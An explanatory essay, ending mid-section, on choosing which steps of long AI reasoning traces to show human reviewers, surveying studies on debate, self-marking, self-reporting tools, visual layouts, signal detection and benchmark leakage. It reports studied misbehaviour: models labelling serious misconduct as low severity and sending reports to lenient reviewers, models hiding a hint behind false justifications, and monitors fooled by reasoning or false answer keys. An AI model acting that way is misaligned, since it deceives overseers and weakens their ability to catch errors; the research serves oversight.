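Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with judges who were in much the same position as a reviewer with a long trace. The judges had to answer hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story each defended a different answer. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the software marked as genuine. Each round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

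Most of the debaters were students with experience in competitive debate. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates. They were right 74% of the time in "consultancy", a comparison in which a single adviser had twice the space for quotes and argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text.

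In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence, while in debate, 46% came from the honest debater missing an argument or passage that would have helped. More skilled advisers would presumably hide evidence better, and more skilled debaters would miss less of it, so Michael and colleagues expect debate's advantage to grow with skill. When they replaced the students with GPT-4, they found no difference between the two formats.

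Later models did better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Most of the wrong verdicts in debates happened because the debater with the correct answer performed badly, usually by choosing poor quotes. So models still struggle to select the right passage, and adding an opponent mainly ensures that the judge also sees what the other side selected.

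Having two models present steps might help overseers even if the models don't argue with each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a control called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither presenter sees the other's case. Comparing this control with debate isolates the effect of rebuttal. Double consultancy would be simpler than debate for a review tool, because both models could choose their steps at the same time.

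The most recent study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), did not use quotes. People judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Each debate had at most 600 words, which takes two and a half minutes to read, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time afterwards.

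Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. A developer who wants an AI monitor to judge debates before a person sees them would therefore have to test that monitor first. Summarizing earlier work, Carro and colleagues write that debate helps most reliably when the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see. A reviewer with time to read only 6% of a trace is in nearly the same position as that judge, even though she may have access to all of it.

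### Training the model to mark its own trace

A model could also point out steps in its own trace while writing it, which would save a second reading. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two small open models to do this. They forced an answer after each step of existing traces. Wherever the answer changed, they inserted a marker followed by the new answer, then a second marker showing whether the model went on reasoning or stopped. After training on the edited traces, the models wrote the markers themselves. Prompting them to do so had not worked.

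The training did not harm performance, and one model improved from 62.5% to 69.2% on a 2025 mathematics competition. The markers also let a small monitor stop unproductive reasoning. It received only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them, and could cut up to half of the wasted text.

The safety test used Hazardworld, a grid in which an agent has to reach objects without breaking rules such as "avoid water". A program checked every move that the model marked as its current answer. If the model's final move was unsafe, the program substituted the last safe one in the trace, or did nothing. Success rose from 46% to 96%, and over 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe move also contained a safe one. Most of the improvement came from the program's rules for classifying moves, which were nearly perfectly accurate. When Cui and colleagues trained a language model to classify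 moves instead, it was never reliable, with or without markers.

The markers work like an answer-share curve built from forced answers, but without the extra runs. However, the first marker comes before any reasoning, so if the model's first guess for the vials is 252, no later marker draws attention to step 2. The models gave the correct answer and then abandoned it in under 3% of traces, so a reviewer who looks for the point where a right answer turned wrong will seldom find one.

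The answer a model marks can differ from the one it would give if stopped at that point. Cui and colleagues describe the markers as strong habits rather than guarantees, and the models in their tests had no reason to hide anything. A developer could check for mismatches by cutting traces at random points, forcing an answer, and comparing it with the last one marked.

### Asking the model to report itself

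Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, relied more directly on the models' candour. They gave four reasoning models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or a human monitor. Each report had to include an exact quote from the session, a reason, a summary and a severity level, so the model under review was in effect choosing an excerpt to show the monitor.

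The test had 150 cases. In some, a hint could sway the model's answer to a science or mathematics problem, or looked like a leaked solution. In others, the model could tailor advice to a personal attribute such as the user's age. GPT-5 read each full session and flagged the cases with something to report. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% as many cases as GPT-5 flagged. The figure rose to about 87% when the instructions required at least one use of the tools, and to 147% when the models' evaluation depended on using the tools.

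Golchin and Wetter's appendix suggests that models did report serious misbehaviour but labelled it as low severity, which differs slightly from the paper's statement that they never reported high-severity misbehaviour. Across all conditions, GPT-5 rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high severity, and the models had labelled 474 of those as low. Those labels would put serious cases at the bottom of a reviewer's queue, so a tool that uses such reports should show the quote and ignore the model's severity label.

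The models also preferred lenient readers. Most favoured the AI monitor over the human one, giving efficiency as their reason. When the human options were a junior, a senior and a lead reviewer, most of the reports sent to humans went to the junior and almost none to the lead. This looks like avoidance, although a single AI judge rated severity, and a model might honestly see nothing wrong with advice that takes age into account.

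Training may help. Golchin and Wetter cite Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to report their own scheming. This reduced undetected cases by more than comparable outside monitors did. In the altered vial trace, a model trained this way might quote its own remark that the order form checks only the division. It would probably still leave out the error in step 2, because a model can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed. If asked for its weakest step, an honest model would more likely name step 4, where it knew it was assuming something.

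## How people read the steps they are shown

A reviewer who is shown the right steps can still misread them. She may see a connection the model never made or miss one it did. The way the steps are presented can also make her too trusting or too suspicious.

### Guessing which step caused another

People tend to read a list of steps as a story in which each step leads to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether that story matches how the model used its own text. They asked 80 native English speakers with university degrees to answer 50 questions each, and offered bonuses for high scores. Each question showed a maths problem and the model's reasoning trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to choose the marked sentence whose removal would make the model write a different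 target sentence.

To find the correct answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model rewrite the target sentence. The model always took its most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain a change. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved all 15 problems. As a hint, participants also saw how the replacement sentence began.

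Participants got 29.0% of the answers right on average, compared with 25% for guessing, a difference of about two answers out of 50. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%.

People's backgrounds made no significant difference to their scores. Those with a science or engineering background scored 28%, and others scored 30%. People with a bachelor's degree scored 28%, and those with a master's scored 29%. People who had seen reasoning traces before scored 29%, and those who had not scored 30%. Spending longer on a question did not help, and people who expected to do well did no better than the rest.

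Agreement between readers was also a poor guide to the right answer. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) A team that has several people read the same excerpt should not treat a shared interpretation as confirmation.

Accuracy was 37.8% on traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, which is below chance, on those written by Qwen3-32B. People apparently understood something about how R1 used its text, although Levy and colleagues call the failure universal.

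Some of the correct answers are also odd. In one trace, the model works out the price of 16 glasses, then writes "Wait, is that right?" Participants most often chose the sentence that calculated the discounted price. The correct answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see," which no reader could be expected to guess. Without it, the model went straight on to state the total. If two continuations are almost equally likely, a trivial deletion can change which one is more likely, and a model that always takes the most probable token will then write something completely different. Counterfactual importance is less sensitive to such near-ties because it compares many sampled runs.

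In another question, the model calculated the number of sheep in Charleston, and participants most often chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The choice was sensible, but deleting that sentence changed nothing because the model had repeated the fact just before the target sentence.

These problems probably make people look worse at reading traces than they are. Still, the participants saw every sentence before the target, so missing text cannot explain their mistakes. Someone reading an excerpt also has to fill in gaps. An engineer who sees only steps 2, 6 and 7 of the vial trace could easily conclude that the successful check settled the answer, although in the invented figures 96% of runs already end at 252 before the model writes step 6. This matters less for the pharmacist, who can work out whether 2,520 doses will cover the loss without knowing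 which step caused which.

### Folding up a long trace

A tool can make a trace easier to read without leaving anything out. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the steps of DeepSeek-R1 traces into consecutive phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and rechecking it. The model also summarised each phase and its parts. ReTrace displays the phases either as blocks that fill the screen or along a timeline, where longer phases take up more space. A reader can click on a phase to see its parts, then on a part to see the original wording.

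Eighteen people each read three traces, one as plain text and one in each of the two layouts. The traces dealt with a maths problem, a history passage and a logic puzzle. Figures in the table are medians unless they are counts.

| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reader's account of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was rechecking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
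| Readers who found the step where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Ease of the task (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Readers who judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 | 17 | 16 |

Both layouts seem to have been easier to read than plain text. The improvements in ease with the timeline and in workload with the blocks were statistically significant. The large improvement in the second row means little, because both layouts displayed the share of rechecking and readers only had to copy it. Reading times did not differ significantly.

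The layouts did not help people judge whether the answer was correct, but the questions were easy enough for almost everyone to check, so the study could hardly have found an improvement. Readers rated the reasoning as slightly more logically sound with the blocks (a median of 5 out of 5, compared with 4 for the other two formats). That difference may be due to chance, but a format that makes reasoning look sounder without helping people judge it would be bad for oversight.

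Some participants were surprised to learn how long the model kept rechecking its work, which a reviewer might want to know. Rechecking took up 88% of the steps in the history trace, and some participants saw the repeated checks as a reason to doubt the answer.

### Marking suspected errors

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, went further and marked the steps that might be wrong. They first surveyed nine experienced users, who looked for errors in a sample trace. Some began with the model's plan, others with its key assumptions, and others with passages where it repeated itself. Several lost track of which premise supported which conclusion once the model started correcting itself. Users also looked things up online or relied on their own knowledge, and wanted a tool that would flag possible errors.

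The resulting tool, ReasonDiag, checks a trace in three stages:

1. A language model splits the trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and identifies the earlier sentences that each one depends on.
2. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence on factual claims. It flags a claim if the sources contradict it, disagree with each other or cannot be found.
3. For logical steps, a language model translates the premises and the conclusion into formulas, and a program called a solver tests whether the conclusion follows. Even a small unstated assumption can trigger a flag.

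The researchers tested ReasonDiag's pipeline on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which a pool of ten annotators had labelled. On average, the pipeline caught 80% of the wrong sentences in a trace, and 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. At those rates, in a trace with ten wrong sentences, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences, eight of them correctly, and GPT-5 would flag about 15, six or seven of them correctly.

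Chen, Sritharan and colleagues prefer to catch more errors because a missed one could force the user to search the whole trace, while a false alarm requires only a quick check. That makes sense for a reviewer with an hour, but one with five minutes might do better with GPT-5's shorter list. Almost half of ReasonDiag's false alarms occurred because it had misjudged an earlier step and then flagged later steps that depended on it. Users can follow such a group of flags back to the first one and dismiss them together.

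The solver's check of the vial trace would be only as reliable as the translation. If the language model translated "allow for 5% waste" as multiplying by 1.05, the solver would accept step 2. It might flag step 4 instead, since nothing in the request implies that the clinic has no stock.

ReasonDiag's interface shows the steps as circles along a line, with suspected errors in red and arcs leading to the later steps they affect. A second view groups the steps into sections with summaries. Users can click a flagged factual claim to see the evidence for and against it, or a flagged logical step to see its premises.

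Sixteen people used the tool on two flawed traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness. A mathematics student started at the wrong final answer of a 97-step calculation and followed the red links back to a subtraction in which the model had forgotten to borrow. Participants could diagnose a factual error immediately when the tool showed the evidence, but subtle logical errors took them longer. Some couldn't see which steps were connected because so many lines crossed.

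### Separating selection from layout

The underlying trace was the same in every format in ReTrace, so the improvements came from grouping, summaries and layout. They show that people find a long trace easier to follow when it has an outline, but they don't show that choosing certain steps helps.

ReasonDiag selects steps, but its evaluation cannshow how much the selection helped. The paper claims an advantage over reading plain text, yet no participants used plain text, and the results are ratings rather than counts of errors found. People might have given similar ratings to the same diagrams with no red marks, or to plain text with the suspect sentences in red. The earlier study of programmers is better evidence about selection because it kept the code display the same and changed which tokens it highlighted.

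### Sensitivity and criterion

If reviewers reject more flawed traces after a change to the display, they may have become better at recognising flaws, or they may just be rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Sensitivity is the ability to tell good work from bad. The criterion is how much doubt it takes before a reviewer rejects something. Researchers calculate both from two rates:

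d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. H is the share of flawed work that the reviewer rejects, and F is the share of sound work she rejects. z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards rejecting.

One hypothetical reviewer rejects 84% of flawed traces and 16% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Another rejects 98% of flawed traces and 50% of sound ones. Her d′ is also about 2, but her c is about −1, so she catches more errors only because she is more suspicious. If half of the traces are flawed, her overall accuracy is 74%, while the first reviewer's is 84%. She needs to demand more evidence before she rejects a trace, rather than get a better explanation of what errors look like.

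Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this approach to study AI overseers. Five language models judged 19 restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Each recommendation came in a correct version and one that broke a single requirement. The overseers always had the customer review that exposed the problem. The researchers varied whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described. They also varied the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation. The shortest account had four steps. A longer one went through every requirement, and the longest also claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the flawed version broke. These procedural traces came from templates, not from a model's actual reasoning.

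The table gives the combined results when the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

| Account shown | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with false verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer accounts made the overseers reject more correct work, but did not trick them into accepting errors. The overseers became more inclined to reject recommendations (their criterion shifted), while their ability to tell correct ones from flawed ones (their sensitivity) stayed about the same. For every 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, a detailed account would lead the overseers to catch seven more errors and wrongly reject 105 more correct recommendations.

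The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-next-80b rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest one, while the two Claude Opus models changed much less. Qwen's stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong, so a developer could not use it to filter out false alarms.

Labelling each review with its restaurant's name solved part of the problem. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons given for rejecting correct work were that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, that reason disappeared, and Qwen3-next-80b's false-alarm rate with the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. But in three of the five models, false alarms still rose as the accounts got longer.

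The study did not test human overseers, so it cannot show whether detailed reasoning makes people more suspicious or more trusting. Chen, Zheng and colleagues point to earlier research in which decision aids changed how readily people flagged a problem (their criterion) but not how well they told real problems from false ones (their sensitivity), and in which explanations sometimes made people rely too much on a system. The study's overseers also always had the decisive evidence. A reviewer who sees only an excerpt may not, and a confident account could then hide an error she cannot check.

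### When the reasoning is persuasive

Exame reported that the monitor in AISI's security exercise missed 51% of violations when it was given the full reasoning and 19% when it was not. More text apparently made this monitor less likely to raise an alarm, whereas the restaurant overseers raised more alarms. Without the false alarm rate, it is impossible to tell whether the monitor became worse at distinguishing violations from acceptable behaviour or required stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

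The monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was checking GPT-6 Astra, and AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. A human reader might not have the same ones. AISI's result also doesn't apply to every setting, since the reasoning usually helped the monitors that OpenAI tested.

Reasoning can mislead a reader when a model uses it to defend an answer that it reached for other reasons. Exame describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models often didn't mention the hint and wrote false justifications for the answer. Any excerpt from such a trace could contain only arguments for the wrong answer. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem. A reviewer looking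 for misconduct should therefore see the model's actions beside its explanation of them.

### What to put on the reviewer's screen

Reviewers need to see the lines that a selected step depends on, which may be far from it in the trace. In ReasonDiag's second test case, the model recalled some baseball statistics and added "but I'm not sure", then later treated them as established. A reviewer who saw only the later line would have no reason to doubt it. ReasonDiag's users rated its links between premises and conclusions 5.81 out of 7, but nobody compared the tool with a version that lacked them. Context also doesn't guarantee that people read a step correctly. Levy and colleagues' participants misread steps even though they had all the earlier text.

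The evidence should have labels too. On the pharmacist's screen, the line about waste from the clinic's request could be labeled "5% of the doses bought". Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that labels reduced false alarms by AI overseers. They didn't test labels on people, but labels take almost no work to add.

Telling the reviewer why a step was selected gives her something specific to check. The jury experiment tested this on a model, which corrected more answers with explanations than with step numbers alone. ReasonDiag gave people reasons for its flags, but the study had no group that went without the reasons.

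The screen should also list the missing steps. For the pharmacist, it could show, "Not shown: steps 3 to 7, covering the division, stock, rounding, a check and the answer." This would warn her against inventing a connection between the steps on either side of the gap, and she could ask to see the assumption about stock. ReTrace's outlines come closest to testing this idea, but readers could always open the full text, so the study does not cover excerpts with steps left out.

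Finally, the tool can collect the reviewer's judgment before it shows the model's verdict. The verdict then can't influence her first answer, and the tool can record whether it changed her mind afterward. Neither interface study tested this. ReasonDiag displayed its red marks from the start, so its users always knew the tool's assessment of a step when they judged it.

This conflicts with explaining why a step was selected, because "the critic marked this step as wrong" reveals the verdict. The tool could start with a neutral reason, such as "this step sets the size of the order", and ask the pharmacist whether 2,520 doses will leave 2,400 after the loss. It can show the critic's objection after she answers. She may still guess that any step on her screen is suspect. Adding a few randomly chosen steps would make that guess less reliable, but reviewing them would take up some of her five minutes.

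## Testing a selection rule and combining several

To test a selection rule, one can run it on traces in which people have already marked the flawed steps, then count how many of those steps it selects. The result depends heavily on what those people marked.

### Which steps count as flawed

Annotators usually mark only the first wrong step. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 traces from PaLM 2, an older Google model, on tasks such as sorting words and tracking objects that change places. On four of the five tasks, annotators read each trace from the top and stopped at the first wrong step, so they didn't have to decide whether a later step is wrong if it follows correctly from a mistake. Their agreement was about 0.98 or higher, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the researchers had picked tasks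 whose mistakes are unambiguous.

Labelling every step is harder. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) asked annotators whether Wikipedia passages supported a step's facts and whether its logic followed from earlier steps. Agreement on the same scale was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. Even this scheme does not define whether a step's logic is correct when the step comes after a logically wrong one.

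Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, applied the first-error convention to 237 solutions that three leading models wrote for very hard physics questions. They marked the first step that commits to a false claim, so an approach that a model tried and dropped did not count as an error unless it included one. They did not look for the step most responsible for the answer, because that would need a second and less reliable judgement. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step and 64% to within one step. A rule that copied one annotator perfectly would therefore disagree with another about the exact step more often than not. It seems reasonable to count a neighbouring step as correct, provided that the reviewer's screen shows neighbouring steps too.

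Other datasets also label the consequences of an error. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a later step counts as wrong if it uses an earlier mistake to advance the argument, but not if it only restates the progress so far. In the invented vial trace, steps 3 and 7 would then be labeled wrong along with step 2, and people could disagree about the check in step 6. Such labels can make a model look better at finding errors than it is. The strongest model in *AgentProcessBench* (2026) judged 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error only 65.8% of the time.

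### Errors that the model never uses

A first-error label doesn't show whether the error mattered. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by checking whether each wrong step led to an answer. They first used Google's Gemini models to cut traces into small steps, link each step to the earlier ones it drew on, and judge whether the reasoning steps were valid. The traces came from three reasoning models working on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

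On average, 79.6% of the wrong steps did not contribute to any answer, 6.0% contributed to a correct one, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. This average gives a set of 61 errors the same weight as a set of 3,398. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 83%, 6% and 11%, so most wrong steps did not lead to a wrong answer under either calculation.

The researchers read 30 of the unused errors. In 12 cases the model had switched to another approach, in ten it had corrected the step, and in three it had rejected the assumption behind it. Two were irrelevant facts. In the other three, the annotation had missed a link, so the real share of unused errors is probably somewhat lower. People also checked 153 of the labeled errors and found that 61% were clearly errors, 19% were errors to some extent and 20% were not errors.

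Whether a rule should get credit for finding an error that didn't affect the answer depends on the reviewer's aim. Each trace contained about 12 wrong steps, so a rule could fill the pharmacist's screen with mistakes the model had already corrected, when she needs to see the one that affected the answer. Someone auditing the model's general reliability might want to see the others too, and a misconduct reviewer would certainly want to see a plan to cheat that the model considered and dropped.

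The first-error convention suits the pharmacist badly for the same reason. When a model makes a dozen errors, the first will often be one it abandoned, and the later error that spoiled the answer has no label. A test of a selection rule for her should mark the earliest wrong step that the final answer depends on. Yeadon and colleagues are probably right that people would agree less about which step that is, but agreement about an error that didn't affect the answer wouldn't help her.

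Some easily computed signals mainly detect errors that the model itself points out. Lee and colleagues found that 78.1% of steps were correct when the model's later comments on them were favourable, compared with 66.2% when the comments were unsure and 45.6% when they were negative. A tool could search for remarks such as "this seems off" without access to the model's weights. But a model that has criticised a step is likely to fix it, so this signal needs testing on errors that reached the answer.

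### Recall at k and three simple baselines

Once a trace has labels, the basic measure is recall at k:

recall at k = flawed steps among the k shown / all flawed steps in the trace

If each trace has one labelled error, the average over many traces is the share of traces in which the reviewer sees the error. The measure means little without a baseline. Random choice, step position and step length are good baselines because none requires information about the model's reasoning.

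Choosing k of n steps at random gives an expected recall of k/n. In the vial trace, a random pair has a 2/7 chance, or about 29%, of including step 2. The table compares this with the other ways of choosing two steps, first counting only step 2 as flawed and then counting steps 3 and 7 as well.

| Rule | Steps shown | Recall, step 2 only | Recall, steps 2, 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average entropy | 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
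| Largest change in answer share | 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First two steps | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two longest steps | 1 and 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Random pair | varies | 2/7 on average | 2/7 on average |

The uncertainty and decision-point rules do worse than chance here. Showing the first two steps works perfectly, but only because the invented error happens to come early. The longest-steps rule's score rises from 0 to slightly better than chance when the labels change, although the pharmacist sees the same excerpt.

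A long step has more room for a mistake, so a rule that prefers long steps will look good if the test allows every rule the same number of steps. Long steps also take longer to read, so it is fairer to give each rule the same number of words.

Position can be a strong baseline, since a rule that picks early steps does well when errors begin early. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* reports that, for choosing where to redirect a failed solution, scores based on uncertainty or position all beat random order and performed about equally well. Redirecting a solution is a different task from finding its flaw, but a developer with a similar result should ask what the uncertainty score adds over picking early steps.

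A useful test needs a fair number of traces. The top-10% test by Wen and colleagues is a form of recall at k, with k set to a tenth of the sentences. They used 300 flawed answers per model and subject, which gives a margin of error of about ±5.7 percentage points when a rule succeeds half the time. That sample is large enough to distinguish a recall of 45% from 15%, but not from 40%.

The test should include sound traces too, because a rule that picks suspicious-looking steps could make a reviewer more inclined to call any trace flawed without making her better at telling flawed traces from sound ones. The standard score for ProcessBench, the collection of marked mathematics solutions, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on fully correct ones, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains. But that score is meant for models that can declare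 a solution correct. A rule that always shows ten steps can't do that, so it would score zero however good its choices were.

### When the test gives the answer away

A rule can also score well for reasons unrelated to finding errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined three benchmarks that ask which step or agent caused an AI agent's run to fail. In one of them, Who&When Pro, researchers create failures by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. For an agent that plays a text game, the steps after the inserted error contained no reasoning text, so picking the last step with any reasoning located the error in 310 of 311 runs, without using the content of that reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which read the runs, located 58.8% of the errors.

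The wording gave the error away as well. A simple word-frequency classifier that saw each step by itself, without the task or the rest of the run, found all 311 errors. In a second agent's runs, where the reasoning continued after the error, the same kind of classifier found 95%. (Some of these errors may be obvious from one step alone, which the audit could not rule out.)

Training on such labels teaches a model to rely on the empty steps after an error instead of recognizing the error itself. Two small open models trained on the text-game runs scored between 99.7% and 100%. Xu and Gao then filled those empty steps with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was. The trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of models without this training fell by at most nine.

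Inserted errors may make uncertainty rules in particular look better than they are. If someone else's instruction produced the faulty sentence, the model might never have written it unprompted, and its token probabilities could show where the sentence was inserted. Testing on mistakes that the model made by itself is safer. On AFTraj, the second benchmark, the type of error made a large difference for a classifier that read one turn at a time. It tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall, but it found 66% of the inserted failures and only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted failures and 55% of the natural ones.

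An answer key can also leak information. Yeadon and colleagues had eight AI monitors check the physics solutions with and without the correct answer. Seeing the answer raised the monitors' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on flawed and sound traces) from 0.637 to 0.796. They caught more errors in traces that ended in a wrong answer, but showed no evidence of improvement on the 24 traces where flawed reasoning led to a correct answer.

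In a second experiment, seven of the monitors received false answer keys. When the key matched a trace's own wrong answer, they flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the flawed traces than with the true key. When a false key contradicted a sound trace, they flagged 58 points more, and in 83% of the new flags they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. Much of the monitors' apparent checking was a comparison of the trace's answer with the key. A clinic that tests a critic with the answer "253 vials" in the prompt would learn little about how the critic performs when nobody knows the right number. The key may also be wrong. Of the 99 physics questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had faulty reference answers.

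### Testing the rule and the reviewer separately

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that good evidence about one part of a review process should not be treated as evidence about the rest. Faithfulness is whether a trace reflects the computation behind the answer, and monitorability is whether a particular monitor can detect the behaviour in question. The paper includes a case study of each kind of evidence failing to establish the other.

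In the first, a model looked for security flaws in computer code. When the researchers removed a pattern of activity associated with one kind of reasoning step, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. The stated reasoning therefore seemed to have some connection to the answer. Yet three AI judges, given the code, the trace and the reference answer, graded the model's analyses correctly only 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have scored by grading every analysis "correct".

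In the second, misleading appeals to authority changed a model's answers. A monitor identified all 22 cases correctly, but a rule based only on the final answer would have done the same. Seven attempts to locate the hint's effect in a compact part of the network all failed. These failures don't prove that the traces are unfaithful, but the monitor's perfect score is not evidence that they are faithful.

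For a selection rule, the corresponding mistake would be to show that step 2 strongly influences the answer and assume the pharmacist will therefore notice its flaw. Recall at k measures how often the flawed step reaches her screen. A separate test has to measure how often reviewers recognise the flaw once the step is shown. If recall is 40% and reviewers recognise 60% of the flaws they are shown, they catch 24% of errors. The second test also needs a comparison group that sees only the request and the final answer, because some people would reject 252 vials without reading any steps.

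Li and colleagues suggest publishing each claim with a short statement of what the researchers examined, which links they tested and which they assumed. For most rules in the literature, an accurate statement would list as an assumption that the reviewer can recognise the flaw.

### Estimating what a rule misses

Once a rule is in use, the new traces have no labels, and overseers read only the steps it selects. To estimate how many flaws remain in the other steps, someone has to carefully check a random sample of them.

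Suppose auditors check 300 such steps and find no flaw. If a share p of all unselected steps were flawed, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence bound:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

Up to about 1% of the unselected steps could therefore be flawed. Forty traces of 500 steps contain roughly 20,000 unselected steps, so even if the audit finds no flaws, 200 of them could be flawed. If reviewers had confirmed 100 flaws among the steps they were shown, the rule's recall could be as low as one third. A single flaw in the sample would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require a sample of almost 3,000 steps with no flaws.

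The calculation treats the steps as independent, but errors in the same trace tend to be related, so taking a few steps from each of many traces is better than taking a long run of steps from one.

It also assumes, optimistically, that auditors recognise every flaw they read. An auditor who checked only the multiplication in step 2, for example, would record that step as clean. If auditors recognise half the flaws they read, the same clean audit allows for about 400 flawed steps. Tyen and colleagues had at least three annotators read each trace, yet at least 17 of 255 arithmetic traces with wrong answers were finally labelled as having no mistake. Some of those answers may have been marked wrong only because they didn't match the expected text exactly.

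One can estimate how often auditors catch flaws by including steps with known flaws among those they review. These flaws should be natural errors from earlier traces, since auditors could learn to recognize deliberately written errors by their style.

### Combining signals that fail differently

Two rules are worth combining if one finds errors that the other misses. In the vial trace, average entropy, the answer-share curve and the influence ranking all choose steps 4 and 5. Using all three would leave the same blind spot, because each depends on the model sometimes doing something other than adding 5%, and the model nearly always adds it. A critic that reads the clinic's request can also fail, but for different reasons.

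Xu and Gao's published figures show how large the gain can be. On AFTraj, the classifier and GPT-4.1 each located 82 of the 163 failures, but only 36 were the same. Showing a reviewer both choices would have covered 128 failures, or 79%. However, much of that gain comes from inserted errors. Of the 55 natural failures, the classifier found 11 and GPT-4.1 found 30, so together they covered between 30 and 41.

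Some researchers merge several signals into one score. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) does this to decide when a model should look something up, using token entropy, stated confidence and the agreement between three sampled continuations. It samples continuations only at steps with certain marker words, which helps keep the extra computation to 8%. But a merged score can hide a step that only one signal flags. If a critic objects strongly to step 2 and every other signal rates it as safe, averaging the signals may keep the reviewer from seeing it. Selecting some steps by each signal separately avoids this.

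A team could put the pieces together as follows:

1. State the aim. For the pharmacist, it is to find the wrong step behind the order, and the labels in any test should match that.
2. Divide the trace into units that a person can judge, usually short paragraphs.
3. Score the steps with several signals. On labelled traces, start with the signal that has the best recall, then add whichever finds the most errors that the first one missed.
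4. Reserve some places for random steps, and don't tell the reviewer which ones they are.
5. Show each step with the request and the lines it depends on.
6. Record misses. If an order turns out to be short, find the flawed step and log how each signal ranked it.
7. Repeat the test when the model changes, with new traces, because the old ones contain the old model's mistakes.

The log in the sixth stage will be incomplete because errors that do no visible harm are seldom discovered. The random steps help fill that gap.

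### Ten steps from a long trace

Suppose the pharmacist's next trace has 500 steps and 20,000 words, and her screen has room for ten steps. One possible allocation is:

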